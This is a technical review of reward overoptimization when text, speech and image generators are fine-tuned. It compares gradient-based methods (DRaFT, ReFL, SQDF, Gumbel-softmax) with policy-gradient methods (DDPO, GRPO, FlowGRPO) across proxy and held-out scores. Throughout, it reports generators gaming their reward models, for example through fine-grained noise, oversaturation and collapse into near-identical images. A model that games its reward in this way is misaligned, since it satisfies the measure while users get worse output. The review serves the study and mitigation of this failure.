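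In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalize tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. Their proxy agreed with an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1% when the responses contained them. With their method, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where it had already declined in runs with an ordinary penalty. The advantage may not carry over to every model, since when Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization, it beat ordinary GRPO for their two smallest generators but lost to it for the two larger ones.

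These results suggest that the held-out reward depends on which responses the generator has moved toward, as well as on the reward model and the KL divergence. Several methods can change which responses it moves toward without a pathwise gradient. A comparison of pathwise and sampling-based training would have to give both the same safeguards.

### What a pathwise optimizer needs in text

The Gumbel-softmax technique lets a reward gradient pass through generated text by blending tokens. Token $i$ has the weight

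$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the language model's raw score for the token, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token. The next step of generation and the reward model both receive a weighted average of token embeddings. This requires access to the reward model's weights and a vocabulary that both models share. Memory is a further problem, because the backward pass runs through every generated token.

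A common variant, the straight-through estimator, gives the reward model only the highest-weighted token, so that it scores real text, but computes the gradient as if the input had been the weighted blend. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes relaxed estimates as often useful but, unlike score-function estimates, biased.

The bias in the straight-through gradient can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a blend with weight $w$ on token B and $1-w$ on token A gets a reward of $3w-12w^2+8w^3$. Token A alone scores 0 and token B alone scores −1, so training should favour A. But the slope is 3 at both ends, so the straight-through gradient makes B more likely whichever token the generator draws, and the proxy reward falls. If the generator is instead trained on blends, the proxy reward of the blend can rise while the text that users would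 see gets no better. For example, a blend with 15% of B scores 0.21, more than either real token. An experimenter needs to score decoded text with both the proxy and the gold model to tell these failures from ordinary overoptimization.

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) ran the closest experiment to a pathwise comparison in text, training a 4-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone.

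| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, blends | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |
| REINFORCE (plain policy gradient) | 0.617 | 0.050 |

The straight-through version gained the most reward, but the test reward seems to come from the same reward model that training maximized, applied to unseen reviews. The proxy gains therefore extend to new prompts, but this test can't establish whether the text improved. Relaxed gradients also don't always have lower variance. Nel sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary less than policy gradients, yet the version with blends had more than 1,000 times the variance of REINFORCE.

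Blends can also destabilize training even when no reward gradient passes through them. *SofT-GRPO* trains on blended tokens with a policy gradient, and its runs collapsed when the experimenters raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 or let unlikely tokens into the blend. The KL divergence rose sharply in both cases. The suggested cause is that the blends left the region of real token embeddings, where the pretrained network works properly. If a pathwise run failed in this way, researchers might wrongly attribute the failure to the reward gradient instead of the relaxation.

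Speech generation offers a direct comparison of gradient-based and sampling-based optimizers, with partly independent measures of quality. Some speech generators are language models that produce sound tokens, which other networks turn into audio. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) introduced DiffRO, which uses Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate from a recognizer that reads the sound tokens. The reward is the log-probability that the recognizer assigns to the intended text. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) applies DiffRO with a KL penalty in a larger speech system.

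In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared DiffRO with GRPO on one speech generator, using the same KL penalty weight and a reward for recognition accuracy. They measured word errors in the finished audio and also how closely the voice resembled the target speaker, which the reward did not cover.

| | Word errors, Chinese | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Word errors, English | Speaker similarity, English |
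|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.28% | 77.64 | 6.07% | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 77.00 | 5.69% | 70.01 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 77.26 | 5.97% | 70.26 |

DiffRO removed more word errors than GRPO and lost more similarity. In Chinese, the two methods lost similarity at close to the same rate: 0.74 points for each percentage point of errors removed with DiffRO, and 0.67 with GRPO. In English, DiffRO lost 2.2 points and GRPO lost 6.1. These ratios are only weak evidence, because the differences are small and word errors are not the optimized reward itself.

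With longer training, GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps while DiffRO remained stable, which goes against the idea that reward gradients cause problems sooner. Gao, Li and colleagues don't report whether GRPO's proxy reward kept rising, so the decline may have been a training collapse rather than overoptimization. They found that some sampled sequences repeated tokens and never stopped, and that applying the DiffRO gradient to such sequences was harmful. They also mention that speech systems trained with reinforcement learning tend to talk more slowly, because slow speech is easier to recognize.

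A text version of this comparison would need a generator and a proxy with a shared vocabulary, a separate gold model to score the decoded text, and policy-gradient and straight-through runs with the same penalty. It could also include a method that uses the reward gradient without blending tokens. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses gradients to propose token changes during training, then feeds the accepted samples into a policy-gradient update. The update is still biased, because the accepted samples don't come from the current generator's distribution. But every sample consists of real tokens, so such a run could help separate the effect of the reward gradient from that of the relaxation.

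## Image generators fine-tuned by backpropagation and by reinforcement learning

In an image diffusion model, the reward gradient can pass from the finished image back to the weights without any blending of tokens. Several research groups have therefore trained the same image generator against the same scorer with both kinds of optimizer. The gradient-based runs need far fewer images to raise the score. It is harder to tell whether they also lose more quality per point of score gained, because the runs differ in samplers, penalties and length as well as in access to the reward gradient.

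### A 200-fold difference in speed

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT and used it to raise the LAION aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A small network on top of CLIP assigns this score, from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO, the policy-gradient method, reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, each of which scores one image, and DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The 7.4 figure comes from a rerun by DDPO's developers, whose original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug.

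If that ratio counts reward queries, DRaFT needed no more than about 250 images to reach 7.4. At its batch size of 4, that is roughly 60 of the run's 2,000 updates, so it spent nearly all of the run at scores DDPO had not reached. Clark and colleagues saw the images improve at first and later collapse into very similar high-scoring pictures.

The aesthetic-score comparison of DRaFT and DDPO had no held-out reward, so the speed ratio doesn't show when either optimizer began to overoptimize. DRaFT was about 200 times faster, but at the same aesthetic score its images may have had the same held-out reward as DDPO's or a lower one.

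The ratio also depends heavily on whether speed is measured in hours or updates. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 against a different scorer, ImageReward, until each method's reward levelled off. DRaFT took 8.4 hours and about 4,000 updates, while their policy-gradient method took 12.1 hours and about 1,000 updates. DRaFT was 1.4 times faster in hours but needed about four times as many updates.

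Different versions of backpropagation also move the weights in different directions. Clark and colleagues backpropagated through the last 1, 5, 10 or 30 denoising steps, or through all 50, and trained a model with each version for 10,000 updates against the preference scorer HPSv2.

| Denoising steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2695 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
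| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 1, averaged over extra noise draws (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |

The full gradient did worst, apparently because gradients explode when backpropagated through many steps. When DRaFT differentiated through more than 30 steps, its gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient, although noise may account for part of the angle. The fastest pathwise methods truncate the gradient, so the full gradient's theoretical equality with the policy gradient doesn't apply to them.

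DRaFT trains LoRA weights, small matrices added to a frozen network, so an experimenter can switch them on for some denoising steps and off for others. After training with truncated gradients, Clark and colleagues had to switch the weights on for at least 10 to 20 steps before the pictures changed substantially. Much of the effect of DRaFT-1, whose gradient covers only one denoising step, therefore comes from steps the gradient never reaches. If DRaFT-1 has a worse curve than DDPO, truncation could be the reason.

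### Four optimizers against one score

Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, DRaFT, DDPO and their own method, SQDF, using three random seeds. The proxy was the aesthetic score in one experiment, with the same 45 animal prompts, and HPSv2 in the other. They plotted held-out preference scores against the proxy, along with two measures of diversity, LPIPS and DreamSim, which compare pairs of generated images. This kind of plot can separate how fast a method raises the proxy from how the other scores change as it rises.

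When the aesthetic score was the proxy, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their held-out scores and diversity fell sharply. In DRaFT-1's sample images, the animals turned into abstract textures and the backgrounds became alike. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score, but its diversity also collapsed quickly, so the loss of diversity doesn't depend on access to the reward gradient.

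DDPO's curve is short partly because DDPO was trained less. Kang and colleagues gave it 500 updates, compared with 2,000 for the other methods, to match SQDF's wall-clock training time. At 64 images per update, DDPO trained on about 32,000 images, fewer than the 50,000 it needed to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 in Clark's comparison. The other curves run until the score first reaches 8.0, a level at which the baselines no longer produced recognizable subjects. Each curve has only six checkpoints, so few fall in the range all four methods share.

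The samplers also differed, with DRaFT using a deterministic one and the other three runs adding noise at each step. Tighkhorshid and colleagues consider deterministic pathwise training more prone to reward hacking. But Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT performed similarly with a noisy sampler, so the choice of sampler may not matter much when the gradient covers only the last step.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty alone would make the older methods behave like SQDF. They trained three models per method and compared the finished models.

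| Method | KL weights tried |
|---|---|
| DRaFT | 0.03, 0.035, 0.04 |
| DDPO | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| SQDF | 2, 3, 4 |

SQDF mostly had the best combinations of proxy reward, held-out scores and diversity. The KL penalty weights aren't comparable between methods, and the sweep for DRaFT was narrow, with the largest weight only a third above the smallest, so a much stronger penalty might have worked better. Still, the sweep suggests that SQDF's advantage isn't due only to having a KL penalty.

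### Reward gradients without the collapse

SQDF is itself a pathwise method, so its results count against the idea that reward gradients alone cause the damage. It stores partly denoised images from earlier runs in a buffer. For each update it takes a stored image $y_t$, runs one noisy denoising step to get $y_{t-1}$, and uses a consistency model $f$ to predict the finished picture from there. A consistency model is a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in a single evaluation. SQDF then differentiates the reward of the predicted picture back through that one step. Its loss is

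$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\hat r(c,f(y_{t-1}))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence from the original generator at that step, $\alpha$ is the penalty weight and $\gamma$ is a discount.

Unlike DRaFT-1, SQDF sends a reward signal to every denoising step, but the signal is weak at the early ones. With 50 steps and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward's weight at the first step is about 0.6% of its weight at the last. The loss doesn't discount the penalty, so the penalty is about 175 times as strong relative to the reward at the first step as at the last. This should largely protect the layout, which the early steps determine, and may be an important reason SQDF's pictures stay recognizable.

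Kang and colleagues also compared SQDF with DRaFT-1 on SDXL, a larger generator, again with three seeds and the aesthetic score as proxy.

| | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT-1 | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

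SQDF finished with a higher proxy reward than DRaFT-1 and did better on every held-out measure. Both methods follow the gradient of the same scorer, so the gap must come from how they use that gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SQDF raised the aesthetic score from 5.46 to 7.87 and ImageReward from 0.93 to 1.14, but DreamSim diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.58.

Changes to SQDF itself also altered the tradeoff between the aesthetic score and the other measures. Without the discount ($\gamma=1$), the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped significantly. A version that replayed high-reward images more often learned faster than the ordinary version, but at aesthetic scores above 7 it had lower held-out scores and less diversity, even though both versions used the reward gradient.

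Clark and colleagues found something similar when they used DRaFT-LV to train on HPSv2, with PickScore, another preference scorer, as the held-out reward. They compared early stopping, a KL penalty, and multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after the full run. Shrinking the weights worked best, so the checkpoints along a pathwise run are not the best models available at each level of proxy reward. The KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, which made it a weak version of that safeguard.

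In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues treated the aesthetic scorer as an oracle that each method could query 15,360 times. PPO trained directly on the oracle's scores, while SQDF and SEIKO, a KL-penalized backpropagation method, trained on a surrogate, a smaller network fitted to those scores. The experiment is therefore not a direct comparison of a policy gradient with backpropagation. "Bootstrap" and "UCB" are two ways of rewarding exploration where the surrogate is uncertain.

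| Method | Trained on | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | Oracle | 6.63 | −1.35 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Surrogate | 7.80 | −1.69 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Surrogate | 7.49 | −1.08 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Surrogate | 7.87 | 1.14 |
| SQDF-UCB | Surrogate | 7.87 | 1.10 |

The pathwise methods maximized a different reward from PPO, so their results can't be ranked on a single proxy. But PPO's ImageReward was about as low as SEIKO's, even though PPO had a smaller aesthetic gain and learned from an exact oracle. PPO's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.30 between seeds, so its low score may partly reflect unstable training.

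### The case that reward gradients invite hacking

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues hypothesized that reward gradients make ReFL and DRaFT easier to exploit. They trained all their methods on 1.5 million user prompts with ImageReward as the proxy. The table gives their results on test prompts from the same collection, with the aesthetic score as a held-out measure. The human ranks come from comparisons on 400 prompts, with five raters for each pair of images.

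| Method | ImageReward (proxy) | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

Reward-weighted training uses only images from the original generator and weights the high-scoring ones more heavily. It gained the least proxy reward of these methods but came second with human raters. A fifth method, which repeatedly trained on its own best images, diverged and came last.

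ReFL reached a far higher proxy reward than any other method, and its images had excessive detail and fine-grained noise, which Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. ReFL may produce worse images than the policy gradient at the same proxy reward, or both methods may follow the same curve of image quality against proxy reward, with ReFL further along it. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it is unknown how raters would have judged an earlier ReFL checkpoint with an ImageReward of 0.85.

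DRaFT's result is better evidence for the hypothesis. DRaFT finished with almost the same proxy reward as the policy gradient, but its held-out aesthetic score fell by 0.14 while the policy gradient's rose by 0.14. On a second set of prompts, DRaFT's aesthetic score barely changed and the policy gradient's rose by 0.21. DRaFT also did worse with human raters.

However, the policy-gradient method clipped its updates and, between reward updates, trained on image-caption pairs from the original pretraining data, specifically to limit overoptimization. DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues published it, doesn't include this pretraining step. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of these safeguards from the effect of gradient access. That would require runs with the same safeguards and sampler. The ReDiF and finite-difference experiments come closer to meeting those conditions.

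Fine-grained noise also appears without reward gradients. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports noisy images with blurred backgrounds after ordinary policy-gradient training, and *GRPO-Guard* shows horizontal and vertical stripes in images from DanceGRPO, another policy-gradient method. An experimenter therefore can't tell from such patterns which kind of optimizer trained the generator.

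In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also describe reinforcement learning as less prone to overoptimization than backpropagation, but as needing more samples. They measure overoptimization by scoring the trained model with other reward functions, a test they call cross-reward generalization.

TDPO also changes the policy gradient. The reward model scores only finished images, so ordinary DDPO gives every denoising step the same credit. TDPO trains a small second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partly denoised image. Each step is then credited with the final score minus this prediction, so the critic acts as a baseline that varies by step. TDPO updates the generator after each denoising step instead of once per batch.

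Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that dormant neurons in the critic, which barely respond to inputs, helped limit overoptimization, while active neurons tended to overfit to early training. TDPO-R, an extended version of their method, therefore resets the active neurons at regular intervals. They report that their methods offer a better trade-off between sample efficiency and cross-reward generalization than earlier ones. If so, a policy gradient can become more efficient without generalizing worse.

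### Overoptimization without reward gradients

Policy gradients can overoptimize severely on their own. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, with four reward set-ups: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked a range of other scores throughout.

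Each run improved mainly on its own kind of reward. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching judge raised that reward's own score, but human-preference and aesthetic scores fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but objects and their arrangement matched the prompts less well, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. All four set-ups produced structural defects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

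He and colleagues measured the losses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion-type generator that they trained with GRPO on two rule-based rewards. One measures how accurately the image renders the requested text. The other, GenEval, checks the number, colour and position of objects. The held-out scores included HPSv3 and PickScore.

| | Proxy reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
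| Before training (text) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| Before training (GenEval) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

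Without a penalty, the proxy rose steeply while the held-out scores and diversity fell. An ordinary KL penalty kept the held-out scores at or above their starting values, but the proxy rose less in the same number of steps. On this evidence alone, the penalty could merely have slowed training, as Gao and colleagues found for language models.

GARDO ranks the images in a batch by proxy reward and by two auxiliary scorers, and applies the KL penalty only to those that rank much higher by proxy reward, about 10% of the batch. It also updates the reference generator periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO reached nearly the same proxy reward as the unpenalized run in the same number of steps, with much higher held-out scores, so it did more than slow the run. Both runs used policy gradients, so the curve relating proxy reward to held-out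 scores can vary even among methods that don't use the reward gradient. The table omits ImageReward and the aesthetic score because GARDO used them as its auxiliary scorers, so neither was fully held out for it.

A smaller change, in which He and colleagues stopped GRPO from dividing by the group's standard deviation, had a smaller effect. The text reward ended at 0.92 instead of 0.93, and HPSv3 at 8.32 instead of 8.11. This fits the idea that the division amplifies meaningless differences between similar scores, but that amplification can explain only a little of the damage here.

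The clipping failure that *GRPO-Guard* describes comes from the ratio of new to old probabilities, which in a diffusion model compares two Gaussians with means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{old}}$. Averaged over images from the old generator, its logarithm is

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right]=-\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The average is negative whenever the generator has changed, so the ratios tend to fall below 1. High-reward images therefore rarely reach the upper limit at which clipping would stop further increases in their probability. In the FlowGRPO run the paper examines, clipping never took effect at the upper limit. The size of the gradient also varied about twentyfold between denoising steps, which let a few steps dominate training.

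The corrected method recentres the ratios and evens out the steps. The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned without a KL penalty. The gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

| Proxy | Proxy reward before training | Proxy reward, FlowGRPO | Gold score, FlowGRPO | Proxy reward, corrected | Gold score, corrected |
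|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |

Correcting the clipping removed most of the loss for text rendering and about a third of it for GenEval, at almost the same proxy reward. The researchers also tried a different weighting of the denoising steps, taken from an earlier method. It raised the proxy much faster, and the gold score began to fall much earlier. A change of weighting can therefore make a policy gradient show the rapid overoptimization that people often attribute to reward gradients.

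These runs show that overoptimization can happen without reward gradients. They don't show that both kinds of optimizer are equally prone to it, because none of these tables includes a pathwise run on the same reward. The text and GenEval rewards also measure only a narrow part of image quality, so a policy gradient can raise them a lot without regard to the rest, which is harder to do with a broad preference scorer.

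### What the held-out scorers miss

The apparent turning point in these experiments depends on what the held-out scorer can detect. On Hong's pairs of clean and defective images, ImageReward picked the clean image 68% of the time, HPS 53% and the aesthetic score 42%. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS may be no better than chance, and the aesthetic score seems slightly biased towards the defective images.

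This weakens the best evidence for the gradient hypothesis. When Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues compared DRaFT with their policy gradient at similar proxy reward, their held-out measure was the aesthetic score, the least reliable of these three at spotting defects. Their human ranking matches the aesthetic result, so the conclusion may still be right, but the 0.27-point gap between the two aesthetic scores is poor evidence of a difference in quality. In Kang's plots, the ImageReward curves are more reliable than the HPSv2 ones.

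Several scorers can miss the same problem. During FlowGRPO training on PickScore, all three components of the gold score rose and their average reached 1.16, so the run had no turning point by that measure. But the images had distorted body proportions, and the faces were nearly identical across random seeds, a similarity that scores for single images can't detect.

Pathwise runs have the same problem. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore for 10,000 updates, and its HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875, about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. But they describe samples from a DRaFT-1 model trained on PickScore as overfitted, with less diversity and realism. PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same version of CLIP, which may be why the HPSv2 score didn't reflect the decline.

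On WISE, a broader benchmark that rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, all of Hong's reward-trained models beat the original Janus-Pro. Training on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, although Hong and colleagues describe the images as oversaturated and unrealistic. They then added ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned to detect defects, which picked the clean image in 80% of their pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Whether the HPS run counts as overoptimized depends on whether it is compared with the original generator or with what training could have achieved with a better reward.

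Scorers that overlook defects tend to place the turning point too late, and sometimes miss it. If one optimizer tends to produce fine texture and the other repeated layouts, a scorer that detects only one of these defects will favour the optimizer whose defect it misses. The comparison might still be fair if both optimizers produced the same defects. Diversity measures catch repetition, and human raters can catch both kinds of defect if they see several images per prompt. The raters in Zhang and Tzeng's experiment compared single images from the finished models, so their votes can't show when either kind of run began to overoptimize.

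## Experiments that isolate the gradient

A pathwise optimizer computes the gradient of the proxy reward with respect to the finished image and backpropagates it through the denoising steps to the weights. An optimizer can also use this reward gradient without backpropagating through the sampler. Some experiments that compare training with and without backpropagation through the sampler suggest that long chains of backpropagation do more damage than the reward gradient does.

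### A reward slope estimated from pairs of images

The finite-difference method of McAllister and colleagues is sampling-based, but its update resembles a reward gradient. For each prompt, it runs the generator twice from the same starting noise. It adds a little fresh noise along both runs, enough to move or swap parts of the picture while mostly keeping the layout. If the finished images are $x$ and $x'$, the method computes

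$$\Delta x=x'-x,\qquad \Delta R=\hat r(c,x')-\hat r(c,x).$$

The product $\Delta R\,\Delta x$ always points from the lower-scoring image toward the higher-scoring one.

The generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is a flow-matching model. It resembles a diffusion model, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image at each step. Training shifts the velocities at all 40 steps of both runs toward $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, divided by the mean squared size of $\Delta x$. The method relies on the tendency of a rough edit to a noisy image to survive into the final image, and never calculates how a change at an early step would alter that image.

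To see what the update estimates, suppose that a small Gaussian perturbation $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, added at one step, changes the finished image by $J\epsilon$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\Delta R\,\Delta x]\approx\sigma^2JJ^{\top}\,\nabla\tilde R(x),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward averaged over the perturbed images. The derivation uses the same integration by parts that makes the pathwise and score-function gradients equal on average.

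The averaging removes ripples in the reward that are narrower than the perturbations. The matrix $\sigma^2JJ^\top$ is the covariance of the perturbed images, so the update is small in directions where the generator's outputs hardly vary. For the earlier two-dimensional generator with one narrow direction, the update would be proportional to $(1,\,0.0001)$, the direction of the natural gradient. The formula describes a simplified method that perturbs a single step and doesn't divide by the size of $\Delta x$, so the real method follows this direction only roughly.

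### The exact slope, with and without the sampler

McAllister and colleagues then tested variants of their method against FlowGRPO, the policy-gradient baseline. They used no KL penalty and tuned the amount of sampling noise separately for each variant. The proxy reward was PickScore plus a tenth of a score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that judged whether each image matched its caption. The held-out reward was the prompt-alignment score from OneIG-Bench, which has 1,120 prompts.

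| Update | Alignment after 200 epochs | Best alignment |
|---|---|---|
| FlowGRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| FlowGRPO with the finite-difference method's sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| Finite differences | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Exact reward slope, applied directly at every step | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| Exact reward slope, backpropagated through the sampler | 66.69 | 68.78 |

The exact-slope variant backpropagated through the reward model and bent every step's velocity in the resulting direction. Its alignment score was 0.66 points below that of the finite-difference variant after 200 epochs and 0.52 points below at its best. The results don't include the spread between repeated runs, so gaps this small may be noise. The exact slope did no measurable harm to alignment here, although McAllister and colleagues warn that raw reward derivatives can point toward reward hacking.

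One possible reason is that all images share the same weights. The pattern of pixels that raises an image's score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model may differ from one image to the next. Each weight update in this experiment combined 8,640 noisy images, so many of these patterns could have cancelled out.

However, alignment is a narrow test of quality. The OneIG score closely tracks the vision-language part of the proxy and could miss oversaturated colours or repeated compositions. The ablation includes no diversity score or human rating for the exact-slope run, so that run may have lost quality in ways OneIG doesn't measure.

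Backpropagating the same gradient through the sampler lowered the best score from 83.73 to 68.78, well below FlowGRPO's. The reward model and the kind of noisy sampler were the same, so backpropagation through the denoising steps is the likely cause of the drop.

The policy gradient explains only part of the gap between FlowGRPO and the finite-difference method. Giving FlowGRPO the finite-difference method's sampler, which keeps the noise level consistent from step to step, closed about half of the gap at 200 epochs and 72% of the gap between the best scores. Someone comparing only the two published methods would have attributed the whole gap to the gradient estimate.

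### Overoptimization or poor optimization

McAllister and colleagues don't report the backpropagated run's proxy reward, so its low held-out score alone doesn't show that it overoptimized. The held-out score tracks part of the proxy, so the run probably failed to raise that part too. PickScore, the other part, could still have risen.

The arithmetic of the sampler makes poor optimization likely. In a flow-matching model, one step without added noise is

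$$x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i\,v_\theta(x_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the step size and $v_\theta$ the velocity. Going backward through this step multiplies the gradient by the matrix $I-h_i\,\partial v_\theta/\partial x_i$. In a 40-step chain, the gradient for the earliest step passes through 39 of these matrices. If each one stretched the gradient by 10%, it would arrive about 41 times as long, and if each one shrank it by 10%, less than 2% would remain. The stretching differs between images, so a few of them can dominate a batch.

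With noisy sampling, the average gradient over infinitely many images is still correct, but a batch may estimate it badly. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this growth and the memory needed to store the chain as the two main problems of full backpropagation.

Other experiments do report the proxy reward. In Clark and colleagues' HPSv2 runs, full backpropagation raised the proxy reward least, so it was optimizing poorly compared with the other methods, regardless of how quality changed.

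Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, saw a similar failure when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of final steps, up to the whole chain. AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score only from 23.57 to 24.93, while ReFL, which differentiates a single step, raised it to 34.95. The number of steps differentiated can't fully explain the gap, because a version of DRaFT that also differentiates one step reached only 26.87. Kim and Sim kept each method's original training protocol instead of tuning it, so some runs may have needed different settings.

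Wang and colleagues describe another failure of this kind in LeapAlign, a method they compare with their own. LeapAlign replaces the long chain with two large jumps when it calculates the gradient. In one run, the jumps landed far from the image the sampler had produced, and the proxy reward itself collapsed.

### What truncation fixes

Wang and colleagues avoid the long product of matrices by running the sampler normally, storing the result of each step, and recomputing only a few steps with gradients. In their simplest method, FlowBP-Sparse, the derivative of the finished image is

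$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\approx-\sum_{i\in A}h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $A$ is a random set of steps and the noisy images $x_i$ count as fixed. Each selected step receives the reward slope from the finished image unchanged, much as in the exact-slope variant of the finite-difference method. The formula leaves out how a change at one step would alter the inputs to later steps.

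In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained against the HPSv2.1 reward model for 250 updates of 64 images each, using several methods that backpropagate through only part of the sampling chain. DRTune differentiates steps spread along the chain, and DRaFT-LV differentiates only the last one. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that scores images.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward quality |
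|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.288 | 22.50 | 0.950 | 3.64 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 23.40 | 1.380 | 3.95 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 23.35 | 1.367 | 3.92 |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 23.29 | 1.379 | 3.89 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 23.31 | 1.443 | 3.90 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 23.41 | 1.430 | 3.97 |

Every method finished above the original generator on every held-out score, including on two larger generators, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base. Training on HPSv2.1 also raised FLUX.1-dev's overall GenEval score from 63.25 to between 65.94 and 69.88. So a pathwise optimizer can raise a proxy substantially without an immediate fall in quality, at least as measured by these scorers. However, each run used only about 16,000 images. The experiments also had no human ratings or diversity measure, so they could have missed a collapse into similar pictures.

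ReFL and DRTune ended with almost the same proxy reward, so they can be compared at one point on the curve. Their ImageReward scores were also nearly identical, although DRTune was 0.11 lower on PickScore and 0.06 lower on image quality. Differentiating through different steps therefore made only a small difference to these held-out scores.

That choice seems to matter more in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which compares training on different parts of the chain with PickScore as the proxy. According to the paper, training only on late steps significantly raised the rate of reward hacking, probably because PickScore favours smooth images. Training on the whole chain still caused considerable hacking, and reducing the weight on late steps helped prevent oversaturated, unnatural textures. SQDF's discount also helped, but it reduces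 the reward's weight on early steps instead, so the evidence doesn't point to one best weighting.

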